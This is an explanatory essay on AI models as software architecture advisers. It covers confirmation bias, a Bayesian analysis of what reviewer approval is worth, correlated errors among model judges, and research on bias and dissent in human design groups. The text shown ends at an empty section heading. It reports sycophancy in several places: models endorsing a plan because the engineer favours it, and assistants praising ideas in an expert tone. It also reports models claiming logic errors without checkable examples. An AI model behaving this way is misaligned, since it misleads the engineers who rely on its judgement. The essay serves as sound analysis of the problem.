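# Language models as design advisers: confirmation of engineers' beliefs and the erosion of software architecture skill

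## The concern and the terms it uses

Software architecture consists of the structural decisions about a system that are hard to change later, such as how to divide it into parts and how the parts communicate. Engineers have long discussed these decisions with one another. Many now discuss them first with a large language model, and sometimes with nobody else. A large language model (a "model" from here on) is an AI system that learns from text, answers questions and writes prose and code. An "assistant" is a product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that runs on a model. Critics worry that the model tends to confirm what the engineer already believes. If so, the engineer misses the objections of people who would have approached the problem differently, and may in time lose some skill at design.

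### Why these decisions are hard to undo and hard to test

*Fowler on Architecture* (Brodwall, 2003) quotes a definition that the software writer Martin Fowler took from a fellow programmer, Ralph Johnson, in which architecture consists of the decisions that people would most like to "get right early in a project". Fowler explains that people want to get these decisions right early because they see them as hard to change.

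The difficulty arises because, once a system is running, other code, other teams and stored data come to rely on its structure, including parts nobody meant them to rely on. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote on software assurance, Shaw (2026) retells a case from a semiconductor plant. An engineer changed the data that one component collected for its own internal use, and users downstream complained because their software had come to depend on it. Architecture also affects what a system can be good at. *Software Architecture Decision-Making Practices and Challenges* (Dasanayake, Markkula and colleagues, 2016) points out that it permits or rules out almost all quality attributes, which are properties a design must trade against one another, such as speed, security, cost or ease of change.

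A programmer who writes a faulty function often finds out within minutes, because a compiler rejects it or an automated test fails. No comparable test exists for a whole design. *Quick Safari Through Software Design* (2014) places design among the "wicked problems", which have no definite formulation and no point at which the work is plainly finished. Their solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, and there is "no immediate and no ultimate test" of any of them. A team can benchmark some aspects of a design, such as how long an order takes to process, but not whether the structure will still suit the business in three years.

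*A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes the difficulty in terms that come from Christopher Alexander, a theorist of design. Designers can judge whether a form fits its context only by noticing misfits, the specific ways in which it fails. A design therefore passes when it shows none of the misfits on a list, and deciding what belongs on the list takes judgement. People often learn what to add from failures. Many questions on the review checklists in *Architecture and Production Readiness Reviews in Practice* (2013) were added only after a failure had reached the live system.

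### How teams usually decide

In many teams nobody holds the title of architect. Borowa, Nowak and Nowak (2026), in *Hidden or Formal Architects*, surveyed 54 practitioners, mostly developers and mostly in Poland or elsewhere in Europe, and found that 38 of their teams had no formal architect. Teams usually discussed design as a group, and a senior developer or technical lead made the final decision.

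Some of that discussion happens at a whiteboard, where people sketch a new structure, work through a proposed change or deal with code that no longer matches the plan. For *Let's Go to the Whiteboard (Again)*, de Almeida, Ahmed and van der Hoek (2022) interviewed 27 architects about these meetings and surveyed 46 more. According to Borowa and colleagues' summary of the study, the architects wanted novices at the meetings as well as veterans, because past experience had not yet biased the novices.

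Bigger changes tend to go through a design review. *Requirements Volatility in Software Architecture Design* (2026) describes teams that write a proposal and then submit it for review at one or more levels, depending on the project's scale and which other products it touches. Etsy, the online marketplace, ran a more open version from 2010, and one of the two executives who started it describes the meetings in Kitchen Soap's *Multiple Perspectives On Technical Problems and Solutions* (2017). An engineer who wanted to introduce something new explained the problem and why the company's existing tools wouldn't solve it, then in effect told the attendees, "Please try to talk me out of this." Anyone in the company could attend. One engineer presented a complicated plan that involved a new programming language and an immature data store. A few questions showed that the data already existed and that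 one database query and one scheduled job would be enough. The author acknowledges that such outcomes were uncommon. The author also suspected that the executives' rank kept some people quiet, and a working group of four or five engineers later took over the meetings.

A team may record a design decision in an architecture decision record, a short document that states the decision, the alternatives considered and the reasons for the choice. Michael Nygard proposed the format in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), so that newcomers would not have to accept or overturn an old decision blindly. Fowler, in *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), suspects that writing a record is more valuable than keeping it, because writing "often surfaces different points of view" that the group then has to discuss. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a focus group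 of practitioners, several participants named drafting these records among the most common and least controversial uses of AI. They also used it for brainstorming and exploring alternatives. A model can produce the record, but the group may no longer have the discussion that writing it used to prompt.

### An ordering system and a team of five

Suppose five engineers maintain an online shop's ordering system. It is a "monolith", a single program that takes the order, reserves the stock, charges the card and books the delivery. One engineer leans towards splitting it into a dozen or so "microservices", small programs that run separately, exchange messages over a network and can go live independently. The engineer describes the plan to an AI assistant and asks whether it is sound.

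Experienced people disagree about when to split a system into microservices. Fowler's *Software Architecture Guide* lists their drawbacks as more distribution, weaker data consistency and the need for operational maturity. His *Monolith First* adds that almost all the successful cases began as a monolith that grew too big, while almost every system built as microservices from the start ended in serious trouble. *Don't start with a monolith*, on the same website, replies that an existing monolith is usually very hard to cut up, and sometimes impossible. Team size does not settle the question either, since *Microservice Premium* mentions a team of 60 with 20 services and a team of four with 200. An engineer can therefore find respectable warnings against splitting early and against splitting late, and a model trained on both can argue persuasively for whichever side the engineer seems to favour.

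The model's answer might call the plan a good fit for a growing shop, name the services, and end with a line about added complexity, all of which could be true. A colleague who once ran such a system would probably start by asking which part of the present program is too slow, and who gets called at three in the morning when the payment service has charged a card and the stock service has not answered. The single program can use one database transaction to make the order and the stock reservation succeed or fail together, but with separate services somebody has to write code that finds and repairs half-finished orders. The colleague might also ask which of the twelve services would have to change every time the shop wants a new kind of discount, because dividing the discount code among four services would turn one change into four.

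An assistant could raise most of these points too if asked what tends to go wrong, but the engineer asked instead whether the plan was sound. That question also leaves out much of the solution space, the full set of designs that would meet the requirements. For example, the team could keep one program and draw firmer boundaries inside it, or split off only payments.

When the colleague objects out of conviction, the objection is authentic dissent, meaning disagreement from someone who holds the opposing view rather than someone assigned to argue it. Shaw borrows an example of how much a discussion depends on who takes part. Eight experts from different disciplines looked at malnutrition in Cali, Colombia. Each described even the problem in the vocabulary of their own field, and they produced eight solutions. Five engineers on one team differ less than nutritionists and economists do, but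 the one who maintains the database and the one who answers customer complaints are still unlikely to describe a slow checkout in the same way.

### Three routes to confirmation

Confirmation bias is people's tendency to seek, notice and trust information that fits what they already believe. A model's answer can reinforce this bias in three ways, which need different remedies.

The engineer can frame the question to favour the plan. If the engineer asks for the benefits of microservices in an ordering system, a model can leave them more convinced just by answering with real benefits. Du (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, compares such prompts to leading questions in law and psychology. Du adds that a long conversation can entrench the premise because each answer builds on the text before it. Du proposes these mechanisms and calls for evidence on them, but does not measure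 them.

The model can also defer to the engineer. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user's stated or implied view when the evidence does not support it. Suppose a user gives the model all the facts of the case without declaring a preference, and the model advises keeping the single program. If the model endorses the split as soon as the engineer mentions leaning that way, the engineer's preference changed the advice. Researchers can measure this with a flip rate, the share of cases in which a model changes its answer after the user objects or hints at a preferred answer. A model that recommended microservices to everyone would also agree with this engineer and might well be wrong, but its advice would not depend on the engineer's preference.

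The engineer may also read the answer selectively and remember only the opening sentence, even if half of the answer concerns the risks. Du makes a related point about users who take an assistant's answer as corroboration when the model has only continued the conversation in the direction they set.

Only a model's deference to the engineer counts as sycophancy. Developers can train models against it, but that training will not stop an engineer from asking a one-sided question or skipping the paragraph on risks. People also do both with colleagues and search engines, though a colleague may refuse the question and ask a better one.

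### Five claims that can fail separately

The concern, as people usually voice it, runs several claims together. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Models side with the engineer. Researchers can test this by changing the view that a user states while holding the facts fixed.
2. Agreement raises the engineer's confidence without improving the engineer's judgement. The extreme case is cognitive surrender, which means adopting a model's output with little scrutiny, as distinct from deliberately delegating a bounded task.
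3. Engineers consult their peers less. A session with a model might replace the conversation at the whiteboard, or it might prepare the engineer for it.
4. Designs suffer. One possible cause is anchoring, staying too close to the first option or figure one meets. A model might equally put forward an option that nobody on the team knew.
5. Skill declines. Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a tool does the work that would have exercised it. Cognitive debt is a different thing: the accumulated gap between a system and its makers' understanding of it. A very able designer can still carry a great deal of it.

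Models might flatter engineers, who might discount the flattery as they would a salesman's. Engineers might talk to their peers less and design better, if those peers had little to add. Designs might hold up for years while the engineers' skill declined, with nobody noticing until the assistant was wrong about something important. Curing sycophancy would not resolve the other concerns, because engineers could still consult a perfectly impartial model instead of a colleague who once ran such a system.

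### Practitioners for and against

HollandTech's *Claude Is Not Your Architect. Stop Letting It Pretend* states the concern most bluntly. It describes the same pattern at three organisations within a month. Someone with an idea, perhaps a product manager or a chief technology officer just back from a conference, asks Claude, ChatGPT or Copilot what to build. The assistant praises the idea, suggests an architecture and starts sketching components, in the tone of a senior engineer who has thought hard about the problem. Three observations by one person show that this happens, but not how often. In some of these cases, the person asking may not be an engineer.

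An essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly instead attributes the weakness to missing context. It credits models with excellent answers to "how" questions and argues that architecture consists of "should" questions, whose answers depend on facts such as an operations team of three people or a freeze on cloud spending. An engineer can type those facts in, but it is hard to know which ones matter, and a colleague's question often makes that clear. The essay also argues that questionable designs used to take months to build, so someone usually noticed the problem before the work was finished. It ends by promoting a course in architectural judgement, so its authors have a commercial interest in the argument.

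In *The friction collapse*, deimos28 worries mainly about skill. Compilers check code mechanically, but design and architecture have no such "fast oracle", and engineers used to develop judgement as a by-product of doing the work themselves. deimos28 argues that now that agents can produce whole architectures, people have to rebuild that judgement deliberately, and that those who don't will understand their systems less and rely on the model more. Willison (2026) quotes a scene by Florian Herrengt that illustrates cognitive debt. A developer asks the person who worked on a feature where its data comes from, and the person replies, "Let me ask Claude."

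Herrington, in *AI Didn't Break Your Culture. It Exposed It*, thinks this concern wrongly blames AI for a habit that predates it. Before ChatGPT, engineers deferred to the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and before that to the longest-serving senior engineer. Herrington admits to having been that engineer, on a team that deferred because nobody had ever tested its judgement. In Herrington's experience, teams that had already written down their decisions and reasons got AI output that fitted their systems, while teams without shared standards got several conflicting ways of doing one job, sometimes in a single file. When an engineer says in a review that ChatGPT recommended something else, Herrington advises asking what trade-offs the engineer is weighing.

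The two essays agree more than their titles suggest. deimos28 also opens with a human oracle, a former colleague whose work nobody really reviewed while the other engineers grew complacent, and Herrington accepts that an adviser who is always available speeds up a habit of borrowed authority. They disagree about whether good habits last. Herrington expects a team that reasons well to keep doing so when it uses the tool, whereas deimos28 expects even a good team's judgement to fade from lack of use. Deciding between them would require following a team from before it adopted the tool to some years after, which neither essay does.

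## What a reviewer's agreement is worth

How much an engineer should learn from a reviewer's approval depends on how often that reviewer approves flawed plans. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the exact amount. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses the rule as a standard to judge whether a change of belief is justified, and notes that in ordinary conversation people usually don't know how informative a source is. Even with invented figures, though, the calculation shows which facts about a reviewer matter.

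### The odds calculation

The rule is simplest in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Suppose the engineer who wants to split the ordering system into microservices is 60% confident that the plan is sound. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and an approval multiplies them:

odds after approval = odds before × (chance of approving a sound design ÷ chance of approving a flawed one)

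If 100 plans look as good as this one, 60 of them sound and 40 flawed, a peer who approves 90% of sound designs and 30% of flawed ones will approve 54 sound plans and 12 flawed ones. The odds that an approved plan is sound are then 54 to 12, or 4.5, which is the original 1.5 (60 to 40) multiplied by 0.9/0.3. This corresponds to a confidence of about 82%. After an objection, the original odds are multiplied by the ratio of the rejection rates instead, which for this peer are 10% for sound designs and 70% for flawed ones.

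Now suppose the engineer asks an agreeable adviser that approves 95% of sound designs and 85% of flawed ones. All these rates are illustrative.

| | Peer | Agreeable adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Approves sound designs | 90% | 95% |
| Approves flawed designs | 30% | 85% |
| Approval multiplies the odds by | 3 | 1.12 |
| Engineer's confidence after an approval | 82% | 63% |
| Engineer's confidence after an objection | 18% | 33% |

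An engineer who gives the adviser's approval the same weight as the peer's will be 82% confident that a design is sound when the evidence supports only 63%. The adviser's objections deserve more attention than its approvals, because it rarely objects to a sound design. But it would object to only about 9 of the 100 plans, compared with 34 for the peer.

The adviser does better than the peer on sound designs, but this hardly helps. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that marks every answer correct. Such a model never rejects good work, but its verdicts carry no information.

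Sycophancy can turn a model with good judgement into an agreeable adviser. A model might be as discerning as the peer but endorse four plans in five because the engineer favours them, and judge only the fifth on its merits. It would approve 98% of sound designs and 86% of flawed ones, so its approval would again leave the engineer about 63% confident that the design is sound. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that treating such agreement as independent evidence is circular. If the engineer hid their preference when asking, the model's approval would once more justify 82% confidence. Hiding it would not help if the model approves flawed designs because it knows too little about the system.

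### Measured approval rates

Researchers often use models to judge other models' work, and some have measured both rates. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models, the newest from 2025, judge feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had already marked the feedback as valid or invalid. Most of the models approved over 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically also approved over 75% of the invalid feedback. At 96% and 75%, an approval would raise the engineer's confidence from 60% to about 66%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the best at rejecting invalid feedback, approved 84% of the valid items and 47% of the invalid ones. Its approval would raise the engineer's confidence to 73%.

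*Large Language Models for Analyzing Enterprise Architecture Debt in Unstructured Documentation* (2026) reports the measurement closest to architecture. Models searched architecture documents for "smells", which are signs of a poor structure. A customised version of ChatGPT found 22% to 25% of them, with a false positive rate of about 9%. If those rates held for whole designs, the engineer's 60% confidence in the design would rise to about 64% if the model gave no warning and fall to between 35% and 38% if it gave one.

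Models can also reject correct programs. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a requirement and a short program and asked whether the program met it. On one set of problems, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrongly rejected 26% of the correct programs and accepted only 2% of the faulty ones. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, it rejected 73% of the correct programs and accepted none of the faulty ones. Under the longer prompt, an approval would be very strong evidence that a program is correct, but an objection would lower the engineer's confidence only from 60% to 52%. In nearly half of the mistaken rejections across all five models, the model claimed to have found a logic error, often without giving an example that anyone could check.

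GPT-4o was a judge in both studies, so the same model can be lenient on one task and harsh on another. Its strictness may also depend on whether an engineer asks "is this sound?" or "what is wrong with this?", and the engineer doesn't know how often it wrongly approves or rejects an architecture in either case.

### Repeated approvals

Suppose the engineer collects three approvals. If they come from three peers who judge independently, each approval multiplies the odds by 3, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 40.5 and the engineer can be about 98% confident. If they all come from the agreeable adviser, and it would give the same verdict on this plan every time, the second and third approvals add no evidence and the engineer should remain 63% confident. Even three independent advisers of this kind would justify only 68% confidence.

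Real reviewers fall between these extremes. Researchers measure the overlap in their errors as a correlation, which is 0 when one reviewer's errors are unrelated to another's and 1 when both err on exactly the same cases. Suppose three reviewers as good as the peer give one shared verdict 56% of the time and judge separately otherwise, which gives a correlation of 0.56. Their three approvals then justify about 87% confidence, compared with 98% if they always judged separately.

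Asking the same model again comes close to the fully correlated case. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between the errors in a single model's repeated answers. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* that wrong answers can agree with each other as strongly as right ones do. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that two widely deployed judges repeated their verdicts with a reliability above 0.95 but were severely biased towards answers in a particular position. Asking again in the same conversation is probably worse. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) concludes that repeated readings of a single line of reasoning share most of their history, so they are wrong together when that history is wrong.

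### How far different models share errors

Consulting a different company's model helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies.

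A formula from survey statistics converts such overlap into an effective number of independent votes. If n reviewers have an average correlation of ρ, they count as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent votes. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy.

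Newer models still have this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The errors of small models that anyone can download had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Adding five of these small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, but the mixed panel's majority was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone, so an independent reviewer is of limited use if it judges badly.

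The choice of the second model can matter a great deal. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on hard science questions, and its measure of shared wrong answers ranged from 0.021 to 0.465 across the pairs. In *SynthAVE* (2026), judges from the same family had a correlation of 0.53 and judges from different families 0.34. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and let sets of five programs vote. Voting achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when one model had written all five. Rewording the request does much less. In the same study, even a prompt that asked for unconventional solutions barely changed which tests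 the programs failed.

A model that disagrees with all the others may well be right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but it is hard to know which one. Jain and colleagues got better estimates by letting any four of their 14 models veto a piece of feedback than by following the majority.

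There is also good evidence that agreement between different models can be informative. Liu had four models from different families solve problems without seeing one another's answers. They were unanimous on 85% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and 99.5% of those answers were correct. On graduate-level science questions, only 77% of unanimous answers were correct, partly because all the models applied the same textbook convention where it did not fit. Wrong answers in mathematics tend to differ from one another, so agreement suggests that an answer is right. A yes-or-no verdict on a design can be wrong in only one way, so models that get it wrong all give the same answer. An engineer would probably learn more by asking several models to propose a structure for the ordering system without showing them the plan, although they might all propose microservices for the same bad reason.

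### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation covers only a reviewer's single verdict on a fixed plan, but a reviewer can also supply facts and options. A colleague may know that the warehouse software cannot handle late messages, and a model may suggest a design the team overlooked. Suppose an adviser approves the split but mentions that a failed payment could leave stock reserved forever. The engineer can check that in the code, so the warning is equally useful whatever the adviser's approval rate.

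The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's verdict is new evidence. The engineer's 60% may already be based on popular articles about microservices that the model also learned from, or on a conversation with the same model last week. In either case, an engineer who becomes more confident because the model approves is partly counting the same evidence twice.

Not all peers are like the one in the table. A junior colleague who hesitates to contradict a technical lead might approve 90% of sound designs and 80% of flawed ones. That colleague's approval, like the agreeable adviser's, would justify only 63% confidence. A colleague known to dislike microservices might approve 20% of sound plans to adopt them and 5% of flawed ones. The engineer could discount this colleague's objection, which would lower confidence only to 56%, but an approval would raise confidence to 86%.

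People who learned the same methods also fail together. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program independently, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, so reviewers who share some mistakes are worth having, though they add less than the same number of independent reviewers would.

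Kohli estimates that panels of people are roughly twice as independent as panels of models. The estimate comes from drawing answers at random from 100 annotators, as if people were interchangeable. It is weak evidence about five engineers who have worked on the same system for years.

### When a model would be the better reviewer

A model is a better judge of a plan than the available colleagues if it distinguishes sound designs from flawed ones more reliably. This is most likely when the engineer can put the relevant facts into the prompt, the design follows a well-documented pattern, and the colleagues are rushed, timid or unfamiliar with the problem.

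The model must also not defer too much to the engineer. Suppose that on a neutral question it would approve 95% of sound designs and only 10% of flawed ones, which makes it a much better judge than the peer. If it endorses the engineer's preference regardless of merit in about a quarter of cases, its approval is worth no more than the peer's, and if it defers more often than that, its approval is worth less.

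A mediocre model can be a better second reviewer than another peer. If one peer has approved the plan and the engineer is 82% confident that it is sound, approval from a second peer with exactly the same blind spots adds nothing. Approval from a model that approves 90% of sound designs and 60% of flawed ones would raise the engineer's confidence to 87%, provided the model's errors are unrelated to the first peer's.

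To apply this, the engineer needs at least a rough estimate of the model's two rates. Researchers estimate them by comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels. A team could try something similar with its old architecture decision records, by showing the model past proposals without their known outcomes. Most teams would have too few cases for a firm answer. If a model approved seven out of ten flawed designs, the 95% confidence interval for its true approval rate for such designs would run from about 35% to 93%, so the model could be a useful reviewer or a nearly useless one.

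## Bias and dissent in human design groups

Research on software architects has mostly examined how they reason, which is easier to observe than how often they approve flawed plans. It shows that engineers made one-sided design decisions long before they could consult a language model. Psychologists have tested more carefully than software researchers whether colleagues correct such decisions.

### Twelve biases and the debt they leave

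Klara Borowa, a software researcher at Warsaw University of Technology, and two colleagues held a workshop in which 14 practitioners wrote down examples of cognitive bias from their work. A cognitive bias is a predictable error in how people interpret information and make decisions. Borowa reports that the six experts noticed about four biases each and the eight novices about one each in *Cognitive Biases in Architectural Decision-Making*, her summary of the doctoral research that grew out of the workshop. The researchers used the results to compile a list of twelve biases.

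Borowa, Zalewski and Kijas (2023), in *The Influence of Cognitive Biases on Architectural Technical Debt*, used the list to study the extra work that poor structural decisions cause later. They interviewed 12 practitioners with 5 to 35 years of experience, most of them current or former architects. The interviewers defined several common kinds of debt, such as a temporary workaround that nobody removed, and asked for examples without mentioning bias. The researchers then searched the transcripts separately for the twelve biases and discussed their differences until they agreed. They counted 70 cases of debt and 155 instances of bias.

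| Bias | Meaning | Appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Staying too close to the first option or figure one meets | 24 |
| Optimism bias | Expecting a better outcome than others get in the same situation | 20 |
| Confirmation bias | Seeking and trusting information that fits one's beliefs | 19 |
| Curse of knowledge | Leaving out facts that seem obvious to an expert | 14 |
| IKEA effect | Preferring what one has built oneself | 14 |
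| Pro-innovation bias | Adopting new things because they are new | 13 |
| Irrational escalation | Continuing to spend on something that isn't worth it | 11 |
| Law of the instrument | Overusing familiar tools | 10 |
| Planning fallacy | Underestimating how long work will take | 10 |
| Framing effect | Judging information by how someone presents it | 10 |
| Bandwagon effect | Choosing what is popular | 8 |
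| Parkinson's law of triviality | Spending too much time on trivial matters | 2 |

Anchoring, optimism bias and confirmation bias accounted for 63 of the 155 times a bias appeared. Eleven of the twelve biases contributed noticeably to technical debt. The exception was Parkinson's law of triviality, which wasted time but hardly changed any outcome.

Several biases often combined in one decision. One team needed a ticketing system, found a simple free one online and adopted it without looking further. Nobody on the team knew PHP, the language it was written in, or asked whether the system might have to change. When it did, the team could not extend it or easily replace it. The researchers attribute this pattern to anchoring on the first workable option and to optimism about what would follow.

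These counts come from recollections of decisions that went badly, and some of the biases belonged to managers or clients. The researchers did not study decisions that turned out well, where people may have been just as optimistic. The interviews therefore show which biases accompany failures, but not how often biased decisions fail.

### Few reasons, quickly found

Herbert Simon, an economist and theorist of design, used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. In *Software Designers Satisfice*, Tang and van Vliet (2015) tested whether software designers satisfice when they reason. They gave 32 computer science students and 40 professionals, who had 16 years' experience on average, short descriptions of six systems. Each description ended with a doubtful conclusion. One proposed replacing all cash tickets on Pakistan's public transport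 with a $4.50 smart card within 18 months, and concluded that the plan was viable. Participants rated their agreement with each conclusion and wrote down their reasons, with no time limit.

The six cases had 51 valid reasons in total. Students gave 6.56 on average and professionals 7.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups spent about four or five minutes on each case. Eleven of the professionals answered questions afterwards, and some said they had stopped once they had the main reasons, but that they could have found more and would then have disagreed more strongly. Four professionals found about twice as many reasons as the others, took longer and relied less on analogies with systems elsewhere.

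The experiment measured how many reasons people gave before judging someone else's conclusion. It did not ask them to design anything, so it only indirectly supports the common claim that designers settle for the first adequate design. The total of 51 also makes individuals look worse than they were, because the researchers compiled it from the answers of all 72 participants, and no one person would list everything the group thought of.

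For the same reason, the study is good evidence for consulting other people. The 40 professionals found different problems: 13 asked whether passengers in a poor country could afford the card, 12 doubted that the infrastructure could be built in time or at all, and 15 noticed that many passengers had no access to banks or cash machines. If each of five professionals independently had a one-in-three chance of noticing a problem, the chance that at least one of them noticed it would be 87%, though that person would still have to mention it.

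### Training designers to object to their own ideas

Simply telling designers about bias does not seem to help. In a small pilot, Borowa and two colleagues gave one of two student teams a presentation on the subject and found no benefit. In *Debiasing architectural decision-making*, Borowa, Jarek and colleagues (2022) replaced the presentation with an hour-long workshop in which teams practised three habits. Anyone who proposed a solution had to name a disadvantage, one member listened for unjustified dismissals such as "We already decided that", and the team listed the risks of its decisions.

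The 44 participants were master's students in 12 teams. Each team spent an hour designing one system, attended the workshop, and spent another hour designing a different system. The researchers transcribed the discussions and classified each argument. After the workshop, the share of biased statements fell from 54% to 36%. The share of biased decisions, meaning those with more biased statements than rational arguments behind them, fell from 52% to 31%. The number of times a bias appeared hardly changed, from 558 to 552, but the students made a larger number of rational arguments. Ten teams improved, and the other two got worse after their members said they were tired.

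This experiment had no control group, so practice or an easier second task could explain some of the improvement. *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese, 2025) used a stronger design. After a pilot, the researchers recruited eight pairs of students and eight pairs of practitioners. The members of each pair had worked together on a real system or a course project. One member, chosen at random, attended a workshop while the other took a break. Later, each person spent up to half an hour alone, thinking aloud about how to improve the pair's shared system. The researchers who classified the statements did not know who had attended the workshop. The earlier students had rarely managed to listen for dismissals, and this workshop taught people to list several options instead.

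About 50% of the untrained participants' statements were biased, compared with 23% of the trained participants'. Trained participants also raised an average of 5.1 sound objections to the ideas they discussed, compared with 1.9 for untrained participants. They did this without a colleague in the room, which suggests that part of what a critical peer provides is a habit people can learn.

The evidence is weaker for confirmation bias, the bias central to the concern about models. It appeared less often among trained participants, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all three kinds of bias, untrained participants showed an average of 10.5 biases each and trained participants 6.3. About half of that difference comes from a single pair of architects at a retail company, where the untrained architect showed 50 biases and the trained one 16. The control group had no alternative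 training, so another kind of workshop might have worked as well. Neither experiment measured whether the designs improved or whether the effect lasted.

Borowa and colleagues found that untrained practitioners showed three times as many biases as students, but the practitioners also talked much more, and about half of the statements in each group were biased. The researchers conclude that practitioners were more prone to bias, perhaps because they were attached to systems they had spent years building. The figures do not show that experience makes architects less objective, nor do they suggest that it protects them from bias.

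### Facts that only one member knows

A group can do better than its members only if they tell one another what they know. Suppose all five engineers on the ordering system know that releases are slow and that traffic is growing, both of which favour microservices. One of them also knows that the network between the data centres is unreliable, another that half-finished orders already cost the company a lot in refunds, and a third that a faster test suite would fix most of the release delays. Each of these three has only one reason to doubt microservices and still leans towards them. If they shared what they knew, they would keep the single program.

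Psychologists call a group decision a hidden profile when no member knows enough to identify the best option, but the group could identify it by combining what its members know. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile experiment in 1985. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best option, but only 18% did when the researchers divided the information among the members. Later experiments repeatedly confirmed that groups do badly on hidden profiles.

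*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) describes two causes of poor group decisions. Groups tend to negotiate over members' initial preferences instead of discussing the evidence. When they do discuss it, they mostly repeat facts that everyone already knows, because more people can mention them, and members tend to bring up facts that support their own preference.

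Disagreement ought to help groups choose better, but the early evidence was mixed. Stasser and Titus gave some groups information that led half the members towards one wrong option and half towards another. Only 12% of these groups found the best option, compared with 24% of groups whose members all leaned the same way. In a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and colleagues, half of the three-person groups whose members each preferred a different option chose the best one, compared with 5% of groups with a single dissenter and none that began in agreement. But there were only three options, so a group with three different preferences always included someone who favoured the best one, and that person might have persuaded the others on the merits.

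The 2006 experiment separated these explanations by adding a fourth candidate. 135 groups of three chose between four job candidates, one of whom was the best when all the information was combined. Groups whose members began by agreeing on a wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began with different preferences succeeded significantly more often, even when all their preferences were wrong, and more often still when one member favoured the best candidate. A lone dissenter helped as much as disagreement among all three members. Dissent helped mainly because groups discussed the case more intensively, and to a lesser extent because their discussions were less one-sided.

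On this evidence, a colleague who disagrees with the group can help even if that colleague is also wrong. For example, an engineer who mistakenly wants to split off only the payment code may still prompt the others to mention the unreliable network. A model that objects to the plan cannot do this if nobody has given it the facts the colleagues know.

### Real dissenters and assigned ones

When everyone agrees, a team can appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this role with authentic dissent in an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018). Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that the researchers had scripted and attributed to other group members. Each participant learned that two others shared their preference for a low award. In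 some groups, a third person argued for a high award, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both versions.

The participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the devil's advocate mainly listed thoughts that supported their original view, while authentic dissent led people to consider other sides of the question. In a follow-up, Nemeth and colleagues measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed, and authentic dissent again did better. It made no difference whether participants knew the devil's advocate's real opinion.

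In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. Conviction may also be a sign that an objection is worth investigating. An engineer who insists, despite colleagues' disapproval, that the payment service will fail probably has a reason, while an appointed critic would have objected to any plan.

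Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues reached a similar result with 201 employees and managers, whose groups were choosing what further information to read. Real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop the groups from selecting information that supported the option they already preferred. Assigned dissent can still be useful, since a team in which nobody disagrees will usually have no critic unless it appoints one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which devil's advocacy and similar techniques improved group decisions, though they suggest that the structure these techniques impose might be responsible, rather than the disagreement.

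### What disagreement costs

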